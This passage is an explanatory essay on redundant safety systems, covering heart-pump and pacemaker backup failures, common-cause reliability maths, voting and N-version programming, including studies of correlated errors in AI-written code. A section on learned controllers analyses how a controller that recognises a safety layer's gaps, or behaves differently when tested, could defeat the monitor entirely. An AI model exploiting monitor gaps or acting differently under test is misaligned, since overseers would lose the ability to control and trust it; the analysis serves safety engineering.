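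The HVAD's motor had two stators, sets of electromagnets that turned the pump's impeller, its rotating part. The design was fail-operational: if a connection between the pump and controller broke, the motor could continue on one stator. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) reports 106 complaints about restarting. Eighty involved pumps in this backup mode, and 10 of those patients died. The other 26 involved pumps running normally on both stators, and four of those patients died.

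Pumps presumably spent far more time on two stators than on one, so restart failures were probably much more common in backup mode. One stator may be enough to keep an impeller turning but not always enough to start a stationary one. Alternatively, a damaged connection may have led people to change controllers more often, which would have caused more restarts. The complaints alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes. Either way, a test that only checked whether the pump kept running on one stator would have missed the problem.

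In 2021, Medtronic could not explain most of the restart failures. It later linked them to friction between the impeller and the top of the pump's housing. According to Medtronic's *Pump delay or failure to restart*, this friction does not stop a running pump. It can only keep the pump from restarting after something else, such as a controller exchange, has stopped it. A pump could therefore run for years with a fault that nobody would notice until the patient needed the spare controller.

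Some batches were much worse than others. The table gives Medtronic's figures as of January 2026. "Event" means a delayed or failed restart, and the last column shows the estimated chance of one within three years.

| Group of pumps | Pumps distributed | Events | Related deaths | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 316 | 13 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Subgroup 2 | 174 | 48 | 15 | 31.3% |
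| Subgroup 3 | 1,026 | 60 | 17 | 3.8% |
| All other pumps | 21,511 | 175 | 37 | 0.4% |
| Total | 23,027 | 296 | 73 | Not given |

The risk in subgroup 2 was nearly 80 times the risk in ordinary pumps, but ordinary pumps accounted for half of the deaths because there were so many of them. Identifying the bad batches helped the patients who had those pumps but did not remove the danger for everyone else.

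Medtronic changed its advice as it learned more. In 2021, it reminded patients to always keep a backup controller and charged batteries available, and never to disconnect both power sources at once. The FDA's *Recalls Related to the HVAD System* records that, from June 2022, Medtronic offered a controller with modified software for high-risk pumps that the standard controller could not restart. It extended the offer to all hospitals that October. In August 2023, it advised patients in the three subgroups to call their hospital coordinator before any exchange.

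Testing whether a machine will restart is harder when stopping it is dangerous. Routine use could expose a fault in the CardioWest console's reserves, but nobody could safely test an HVAD restart, because the test would require stopping the pump.

The FDA's HVAD records also include a battery problem. In June 2022, Medtronic warned that some batteries could fail to power the controller or could appear charged when they were not. A patient would have no reason to replace a battery that appeared charged.

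### A pacemaker's simple backup

Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers have the closest medical parallel here to a safety layer around a complicated controller. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly, and its main computer can adjust those pulses to the patient's needs. If that computer fails, a much simpler circuit can take over permanently, in what the company calls Safety Mode.

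Boston Scientific (2026) explains that Safety Mode uses dedicated hardware and works independently of the main processor, its program and its memory. It starts after three system resets within about 48 hours. The company treats repeated resets as a sign that one of the main components has failed, so the pacemaker does not return to normal operation and doctors have to replace it.

This is a sensible guard against software faults, because the circuit does not use the main program. But it has no information about the individual patient, so its designers had to choose fixed settings for everyone. Boston Scientific's document compares these with the usual factory settings.

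| Setting | Usual factory setting | Safety Mode | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum heart rate | 60 beats per minute in a standard pacemaker | 72.5 beats per minute | The two upper chambers may fall out of step with the lower ones |
| Pulse strength | 3.5 volts | 5 volts | The pulse may make nearby muscle twitch |
| Pulse length | 0.4 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | The pulse uses more energy |
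| Smallest heart signal it detects | 2.5 millivolts | 0.25 millivolts | The device may mistake other signals for heartbeats |

The last setting caused the most trouble. A pacemaker normally holds back its pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat. In Safety Mode it can detect signals a tenth as strong as usual, and it measures them between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case. Electrical activity from muscles between these points can look like a heartbeat, so the device withholds its pulse even though the heart has not beaten.

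Boston Scientific's backup measured signals with one electrode on the wire, rather than the more selective two, because it had to work for every patient and some have only one usable electrode. This made it less suitable for the patients who depended on their pacemakers most. When a heart barely beats on its own, a withheld pulse can cause fainting or death.

### How a weak battery triggered the backup

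A manufacturing problem in the batteries sent many of these pacemakers into Safety Mode even though their computers had not failed. The problem raised the batteries' impedance, or internal resistance to current. When a pacemaker draws current, its battery's voltage drops below the resting voltage by the current multiplied by this resistance, so doubling the resistance doubles the drop at the same current.

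According to the charity Arrhythmia Alliance, some tasks, such as wireless communication and automatic memory checks, briefly needed more power, and the voltage fell below a minimum level and the pacemaker reset itself. The reset interrupted the task, but a later demanding task could cause another reset. Three resets within 48 hours started Safety Mode. The charity said that about 13% of the devices made before September 2018 could be affected, and that the problem appeared only in the last four years of battery life.

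Safety Mode had its own circuit, but it drew on the same battery. The energy in a pacing pulse is proportional to its length multiplied by the square of its voltage. At the settings in the table, each Safety Mode pulse therefore uses about five times as much energy as a standard one, if the electrical resistance of the wire and heart stays the same. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* warned doctors that the mode used more power and could make estimates of the remaining battery life wrong.

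According to Arrhythmia Alliance, the designers intended Safety Mode to provide three months of basic pacing, but doctors could not rely on this when the battery had high impedance. The backup had been designed for a broken computer, and now it had to run on a failing battery. A second battery might have helped, but it would have taken up space in a small implant and would not have corrected the oversensitive heartbeat detection, which could interrupt pacing even with a good power supply.

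The trigger was also partly at fault. Three resets could result from a broken processor, which needed a permanent replacement, or from a battery that could still run the pacemaker if the device avoided heavy loads. The pacemaker handled both cases the same way. An irreversible switch protects against a computer that repeatedly seems to recover and then fails again, but it cannot be undone if the diagnosis was wrong.

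Patients might not know that their pacemaker had switched to Safety Mode. The FDA told doctors that they could identify the switch only during an office visit or through remote monitoring. Some of the company's implanted defibrillators beep in Safety Mode, but the company does not list this feature for its pacemakers. Replacing the device was also risky because electrical tools used in the operation could stop the pacing, so some patients needed a temporary pacing wire.

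### How much harm Safety Mode caused

When the problem became public in December 2024, the FDA knew of 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* listed four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue. US reporting rules count surgery to prevent permanent harm as a serious injury, so many of these cases may have been early pacemaker replacements. The increase may also partly reflect greater awareness among doctors and a wider recall.

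*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, compared Safety Mode with equivalent modes from Abbott, Medtronic and Biotronik, using an FDA database of reported problems from 2021 to 2024. Of 574 major adverse events, 525 involved Safety Mode, 31 involved Abbott's mode, 18 involved Medtronic's and none involved Biotronik's.

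These figures exaggerate the difference if Boston Scientific's pacemakers entered their backup mode more often, as the battery problem would suggest. The database does not show how many pacemakers entered each mode without incident. The details of the fainting episodes are stronger evidence of a difference. Hauser and colleagues found 349 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, 204 of them with reports of interrupted pacing, and found no such reports for the Abbott and Medtronic modes.

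The number of battery faults cannot easily explain that contrast. Publicity might explain part of it, since people reporting a problem after the recall would know to mention interrupted pacing. But Boston Scientific itself says the sensitive setting can pause pacing, so there is good reason to think the design contributed. Hauser and colleagues concluded that Safety Mode may be unsafe for people who depend on their pacemakers.

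The exact counts are less certain. A conference abstract by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), also titled *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, reported six deaths from 2014 to 2024, while the other study's search found 13 from 2021 to 2024 alone. The abstract left out Biotronik, but that does not explain the lower count, because Biotronik's mode had no major events in the other study. The two searches probably used different rules for including reports. In both, Safety Mode accounted for more than 80% of the major events. According to the abstract, Boston Scientific had warned of pauses lasting about 20 seconds.

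### Fixing the pacemakers

Boston Scientific released a software update in August 2025 to keep the battery problem from triggering Safety Mode outside a clinic. The update tested the battery's impedance and, when it was too high, turned off wireless communication, one of the loads that had been causing the resets. This was reasonable because patients needed pacing much more than a wireless connection.

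The update also had faults. Wireless communication did not always turn off completely, and a nearby magnet could distort the battery test and turn wireless communication off unnecessarily. While investigating, the company found a third potential fault that could leave the battery reading stuck, but it had no reports of this in patients. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*, the company said the two known faults did not affect pacing. It urged doctors to keep installing the update while it prepared a correction.

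The advice to turn off wireless communication was probably right. It reduced the chance of a dangerous switch into Safety Mode without the surgery needed to replace a pacemaker early, and a lost connection is usually less dangerous than interrupted pacing. But it also left some patients without remote monitoring, which is one of the few ways to discover that a pacemaker has entered Safety Mode.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) says that the next update, in March 2026, corrected the faults in the earlier software and effectively reduced the risk of Safety Mode in daily life. The company also widened its warning to all the family's extended-life dual-chamber pacemakers and all its cardiac resynchronisation pacemakers, which coordinate the two ventricles. It estimated that 7.6% of these devices would need early replacement because high impedance would disable their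 wireless connection, and that their battery life would fall by an average of about 11%.

The estimate came from more than 123,000 US devices, but they had run the previous software for no more than three months. Boston Scientific is developing another update to improve the battery test. The FDA has said that one of the pacemaker's battery warnings may be too sensitive, which could lead doctors to replace devices that would have kept working. The FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) refers readers to the March correction for current advice, and the latest entry in its timeline, from 12 June 2026, does not announce a newer recall.

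Even with the new software, a pacemaker can draw enough power to trigger Safety Mode when clinic staff communicate with it by holding a wand over the patient's chest. The warning about this risk applies to patients who depend on their pacemakers, do not have remote monitoring, and have one of the models in the wider warning with three years or less of battery life remaining. Because they have no remote monitoring, these patients also rely most on clinic visits.

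## Reliability theory: when a second layer lowers the risk

The pacemaker's Safety Mode had its own circuit but shared a battery with the computer it replaced. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how often systems fail, shows how much sharing a part can raise the risk that both layers fail.

### Failures that two parts share

Suppose an artificial heart has two controllers, either of which can keep it pumping, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, meaning that one controller's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, the probability that both fail that month is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the risk with one controller.

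Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, in which ten safety techniques for an AI system each fail with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between, and the general rule covers them all:

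P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is only correct if A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen call two parts positively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. Common-cause failures have this effect. Negative dependence is also possible, for example if a designer builds the backup for the conditions in which the main part fails.

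The usual way to calculate the effect of shared failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a part's failures that disable all the redundant parts together. If each part fails with probability *p*, then for two parts

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)*p*]² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 0.0095² + 0.0005, or about 0.0006. That is six times the figure for independent controllers, even though only one failure in twenty is shared. A third identical controller would hardly help, because the shared term would stay at 0.0005. Halving β would cut the total by about 40%.

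Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β directly, so they often estimate it with a checklist. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit of a safety system and 1% to 10% for its sensors and valves. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30% and puts the most weight on operating procedures, followed by physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC scores seem a bit arbitrary, so a β of 5% for ordinary equipment is only a reasonable guess.

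Guessing how often two layers will fail together is harder for software, because programs can fail together without sharing any parts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. For example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, but both fail on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of them, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Experiments with separately written programs have found this kind of dependence.

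The same could happen to a learned controller and its safety layer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning just to perceive the other vehicles. A cyclist in heavy rain could be hard for both the controller and the guard to perceive.

### Faults that stay hidden between tests

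A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. If hidden faults appear at a rate λ and staff test the backup at intervals of τ, its probability of being broken rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one. The average is λτ/2. For two parts, either of which is enough, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average as

P(both broken) ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The 3 appears because the chance that both have failed separately grows with the square of the time since the last test. If λτ is 0.02, each part is broken 1% of the time on average, and with a β of 5%, both are again broken at once about 0.0006 of the time. Testing twice as often lowers this to about 0.0003.

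More frequent tests therefore reduce both shared and separate failures, while a third copy reduces only the separate ones. But the formula assumes that each test finds every fault and does no damage, and a restart test on a patient's HVAD heart pump would have violated the second assumption.

### One power supply or two

Now suppose the two heart controllers both run on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.002. When it fails, both controllers stop, so it adds almost its full probability to the total:

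0.002 + 0.0006 ≈ 0.0026

The supply is five times as reliable as either controller, but it now causes more than three-quarters of the pair's failures. If each controller has its own supply of the same quality, a single supply failure stops only one of them. Each controller's chance of stopping separately rises from 0.0095 to about 0.0115, and the total becomes

0.0115² + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006

The second supply removes about three-quarters of the risk, as long as the two supplies are separate. If 5% of supply failures affected both, perhaps because both plug into the same wall circuit, the total risk would rise to about 0.0007.

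In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center explain when engineers can reasonably assume independence. They accept the assumption for physical faults if the parts have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated, and are adequately shielded from their surroundings. They do not accept it for design errors. In the example, separate wiring would not remove whatever part of the remaining 0.0005 comes from a bug in both controllers.

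The benefit also depends on what a power cut does to the machine. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that most such systems in industry shut the process down when they lose power, which can make them prone to unnecessary shutdowns. A shared supply adds 0.002 to the probability of an unnecessary shutdown in such a plant, but in an artificial heart or a car at motorway speed it adds that amount to the probability of a disaster.

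### Voting on when to stop

A safeguard that can stop a machine may miss a real danger or trip when nothing is wrong. Engineers can trade one error against the other by using *voting*. In a *k*-out-of-*n* arrangement, the safeguard has *n* channels, which may each have their own sensor, and it stops the machine when at least *k* of them signal danger.

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's guide to industrial safety systems, illustrates this with switches. An electric current keeps the plant running, and each channel can open a switch to cut it. Two switches in series form a one-out-of-two vote, because either one can cut the current. Two in parallel form a two-out-of-two vote, because the current flows until both open.

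The table is for channels that each miss a danger with probability 0.01 and trip falsely with the same probability. The last two columns include the assumption that 5% of each kind of error affects every channel.

| Arrangement | Misses, independent | False trips, independent | Misses, 5% shared | False trips, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0006 | 0.0194 |
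| Two-out-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0194 | 0.0006 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

A one-out-of-two system misses a danger only if both channels miss it, with probability *p*², but it trips falsely if either channel gives a false alarm, with probability 2*p* − *p*². In a two-out-of-two system, these two probabilities are swapped. A two-out-of-three system makes either kind of error when at least two of its three channels make it, with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

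Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a *k*-out-of-*n* vote against misses is an (*n* − *k* + 1)-out-of-*n* vote against false trips. It tolerates *n* − *k* channels that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that respond when they shouldn't. Engineers who rely on voting alone can reduce both errors only by adding channels.

Shared errors reduce the difference between voting arrangements. One-out-of-two voting misses two-thirds fewer dangers than two-out-of-three if the channels are independent, but only about a quarter fewer if 5% of errors are shared. Calculations that ignore shared errors can greatly overstate the benefit of voting. According to Kenexis, two-out-of-two voting cuts the rate of false trips by a factor of about 1,500 compared with one channel. The standard formula for independent channels gives the same figure if repairs take 72 hours. If 5% of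 false trips were shared, the reduction could not exceed a factor of 20.

Some false trips happen even when every channel is working properly. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight or the flame from welding. Three identical detectors pointing the same way would probably all react, so voting would not help.

### Why a heart and a restraint need different votes

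An artificial heart should stop only if every source of pumping fails. Its controllers and power supplies are like switches in parallel, where one closed switch keeps the current flowing. If engineers added a monitor that could stop the pump, a one-out-of-two vote, in which either channel can trigger a stop, would nearly double the chance of a needless stop, which would kill the patient.

A restraint on a software agent can often use the opposite arrangement. If two separate checkers examine each command and either can block it, they act like switches in series. This makes sense when a false alarm might delay the user by only a few minutes but a company might lose its records if a dangerous command gets through.

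The choice also depends on how often real dangers occur. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A false trip is possible on the other 999, so even a cheap one adds up. With the independent error rates in the table, the expected harm per command is

0.001 × P(miss) × (harm of a miss) + 0.999 × P(false trip) × (harm of a false trip)

One-out-of-two beats two-out-of-two if a miss is more than 999 times as harmful as a false trip. Two-out-of-three beats both when a miss is between about 10 and 99,000 times as harmful. One-out-of-two is best above that range and two-out-of-two below it.

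For an agent that could destroy something irreplaceable, the ratio might well exceed 99,000. It is probably much lower for a car, because a false trip can cause a crash. A car may therefore need three channels, or a safety layer that can do something gentler than brake. The voting mechanism also has to be very reliable, because its failures add to the total just as those of a shared power supply do.

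### What a test without failures proves

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and engineers often have to estimate it from tests in which nothing failed. The CardioWest bench tests, for example, accumulated 6,715 failure-free days on eleven hearts. The FDA describes three sets of tests. Four hearts ran for 180 days. Another four began a run-to-failure test in December 1998 and were still running at the time of the summary. The company used the last three, which had passed their three-year sterilisation date, to see whether long storage weakened the material. None showed appreciable wear.

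If failures occur at a constant rate with a mean time of θ days between them, the probability of seeing none in *T* days is

P(no failures) = e^(−*T*/θ)

A heart with a short mean life could have survived the tests by luck. The 90% lower confidence bound on the mean life, θ, is the value at which the chance of surviving them would have been only 10%. Setting e^(−6715/θ) equal to 0.10 gives θ = 6,715/2.303, or about 2,916 days. At 95% confidence, the bound falls to about 2,240 days.

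The FDA's reliability figures follow from the 90% bound: 0.99 at 30 days, 0.98 at 60 days and 0.88 at a year.

Each heart had run for about 610 days on average. The mean life of 2,916 days therefore relies heavily on assuming a constant failure rate, which treats eleven hearts running for 610 days as equivalent to one running for 18 years. The tests are better evidence about the first year or two of use than about the tenth. They were also run on laboratory equipment, and investigators could never reproduce the way the one diaphragm that tore in a patient had failed. The bound apparently covers only the hearts, since the FDA describes the tests of the console's backup air and power separately and gives no failure rate for them.

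### A million hours for a learned controller

The same formula shows how much testing a learned controller would need. To show with 90% confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, its developer would need 2.303 million hours (about 263 years) of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running at once could accumulate those hours in 96 days. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 3.9 million hours.

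The copies need to be tested in different situations, because running identical networks on identical inputs adds no new evidence about the design. In the CardioWest tests, by contrast, each heart was physically separate and could wear out at a different time.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. They ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is then

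P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After a million hours without failure, the chance of running another million without failure is only 50%. Raising that chance to 90% would take nine million failure-free hours of testing. An observer who wants to conclude that the median life is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe it before the test begins.

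That belief can be reasonable if engineers understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method in which, if there is strong prior evidence that a system has no serious faults, *n* hours of successful testing can support confidence in about 10*n* more. Developers can then release a few copies, gather experience, and extend the claim year by year. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to systems with machine-learned parts, because nobody understands trained networks well enough to supply the prior evidence.

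The calculations also assume that conditions do not change. Butler and Finelli start with a probability *p* of failure on each input. For a program that handles *K* inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

A controller that makes ten decisions a second handles 36,000 inputs per hour, so a limit of one failure in a million hours requires *p* to be below about 3 in 100 billion. The formula holds only if *p* is constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

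Littlewood and Strigini add that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real use. They know of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it will be in another. A million hours of driving on dry Arizona roads would therefore not establish a car's failure rate in a Norwegian winter.

Retraining changes the controller itself. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar case, in which a programmer fixes a bug and may introduce a worse one. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. This is slow when faults are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a driving model every month can't simply add up the hours from all the model's versions.

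### When the controller affects what the safeguard misses

A safety layer seems to offer a way around this testing problem. Suppose a learned driver causes a dangerous situation less than once in 10,000 hours, and a separate layer misses fewer than one in a hundred such situations. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one accident in a million hours. To show this with 90% confidence for each part, the developer would need about 23,000 trouble-free hours for the driver and 230 staged dangers that the layer handled correctly, instead of 2.3 million hours.

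Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". The risk is

P(accident) = P(controller causes a danger) × P(layer fails, given that danger)

The layer's chance of failing depends on the kind of danger it faces, and the controller determines the mix of dangers. In an example with invented numbers, the layer misses 0.1% of the dangers it handles well and 50% of those it handles badly, so its overall failure rate can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, depending on the mix.

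| Per million hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers the layer handles well | 98 | 10 |
| Dangers the layer handles badly | 2 | 4 |
| All dangers | 100 | 14 |
| Accidents | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of dangers the layer misses | 1.1% | 14% |

Retraining has made the driver about seven times safer on its own, but the car now has nearly twice as many accidents, even though the safety layer has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues found in a simulated car that more training could indeed make a safety monitor less effective, and that the car could become less safe even as its learned driver improved.

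None of this requires the driver to respond to the layer, but strategic failure makes the problem worse. Training that penalises the driver for the layer's interventions removes the dangers in the first row of the table but leaves those in the second. The layer then intervenes less and less often, which its developer could easily mistake for safety.

A controller that reasons about the layer could remove its benefit entirely. Suppose the layer would miss a harmful action in 1% of situations. A controller that misbehaves at random in 1% of situations causes harm with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If it can recognise the layer's gaps and misbehaves only in them, the layer blocks none of its harmful actions, and the probability of harm is 0.01, the same as with no layer.

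Even a little of this behaviour has a large effect. If 5% of the controller's misbehaviour exploits a gap and the rest is random, the probability of harm is

0.01 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.0006

This matches the result for two heart controllers with a β of 5%. But engineers can estimate β for hardware from past failures and expect it to stay roughly the same next year. The strategic share could change with each round of training, or when the controller learns something new about its safeguard. A controller that recognises tests and behaves differently in them also breaks the assumption of unchanging conditions, so many hours of safe tests might be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

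Dung and Mai conclude from the problem of shared failures that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces the combined failure rate to 2%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, reduces it to 5%. Dung and Mai's analysis mainly covers methods of training AI to behave well, and it tentatively finds that many of these share ways of failing.

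Two very different layers may still not fail independently if the controller looks for gaps, because it can wait for a situation that both would miss. The worst-case failure rate then matters more than the average. If engineers can show that a layer fails at most 1% of the time whatever the controller does, they can again multiply the risk by 0.01. Showing this is more realistic for a simple limit, such as a fixed cap on a motor's force, than for a layer that has to judge whether an action is harmful.

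A separate power supply helps with one part of that proof. If a learned controller shared a supply with its safety layer, it might, by accident or otherwise, pull the voltage down as the pacemaker's computer did. Giving the layer its own supply would remove that influence, but the controller could still take any harmful action that the layer fails to recognise.

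## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail separately

Copies of a program share its design errors, so in the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming. Several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The benefit is very large if the versions fail independently, but for years nobody tested whether they do.

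### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was a simplified anti-missile system that read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

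An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so the researchers could fix them first. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same fault from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed if any result differed from that of a 28th, heavily tested program. The students' programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

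To test independence, the researchers used each program's own failure rate to calculate *P*, the probability that two or more programs would fail on the same input by chance. They compared this with *K*, the number of inputs on which it happened, out of *n* inputs in all:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

If the programs had failed independently, their failure rates would have produced about 127 shared failures in a million inputs. The researchers counted 1,255, which gives a *z* of about 100. A *z* of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

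Some of the shared faults were mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot the case of a 180-degree angle when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding, not the specification.

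The experiment used one small programming problem, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that appeared in other people's programs.

### Why some inputs defeat several programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already modelled mathematically how inputs that are hard for everyone make programs fail together. Imagine every program that people might write to a given specification, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a particular input. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

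P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The usual calculation for independent failures includes only the first term. It is correct only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely for most software.

They illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the probability of two tails would be 0.25 if the coins were independent. It is actually 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

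The difference is tiny here because the two conditions are similar. It can be much larger for good software, where most inputs cause no failures and a few cause many. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 0.0002. Yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, rather than the five it would need if failures were independent.

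Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a program chosen at random fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 0.648. Voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the programs fail.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

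Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. They could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, worked on that study. On independence alone, Knight and Leveson had the better case.

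Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when a majority of versions make similar errors at the same time. If their errors differ, the voter can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the machine has a safe state. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. This works because trains can stop safely, but an artificial heart must keep pumping.

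In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 18, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

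They advised against relying on the method when lives depend on extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical systems need.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made separate versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case screening and were then run on a million random inputs.

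Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Programs written in different languages and by different agents shared failures, many of which came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

The table compares this with the earlier experiments. Kelly's used only 100 inputs, which he may have chosen to be difficult.

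| Experiment | Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 700 | 40 | 18 times |
| NASA-led study, four universities | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Kelly, UCLA | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but voting helped them much less, probably because their shared failures involved more programs at once. An average trio of AI programs failed on about 30% of the inputs that caused shared failures, compared with about 3% for the students' programs.

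*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share of the possible improvement achieved fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

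### Mistakes that AI models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

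In the first collection, pairs of models agreed on 42% of these questions, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were also correlated in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

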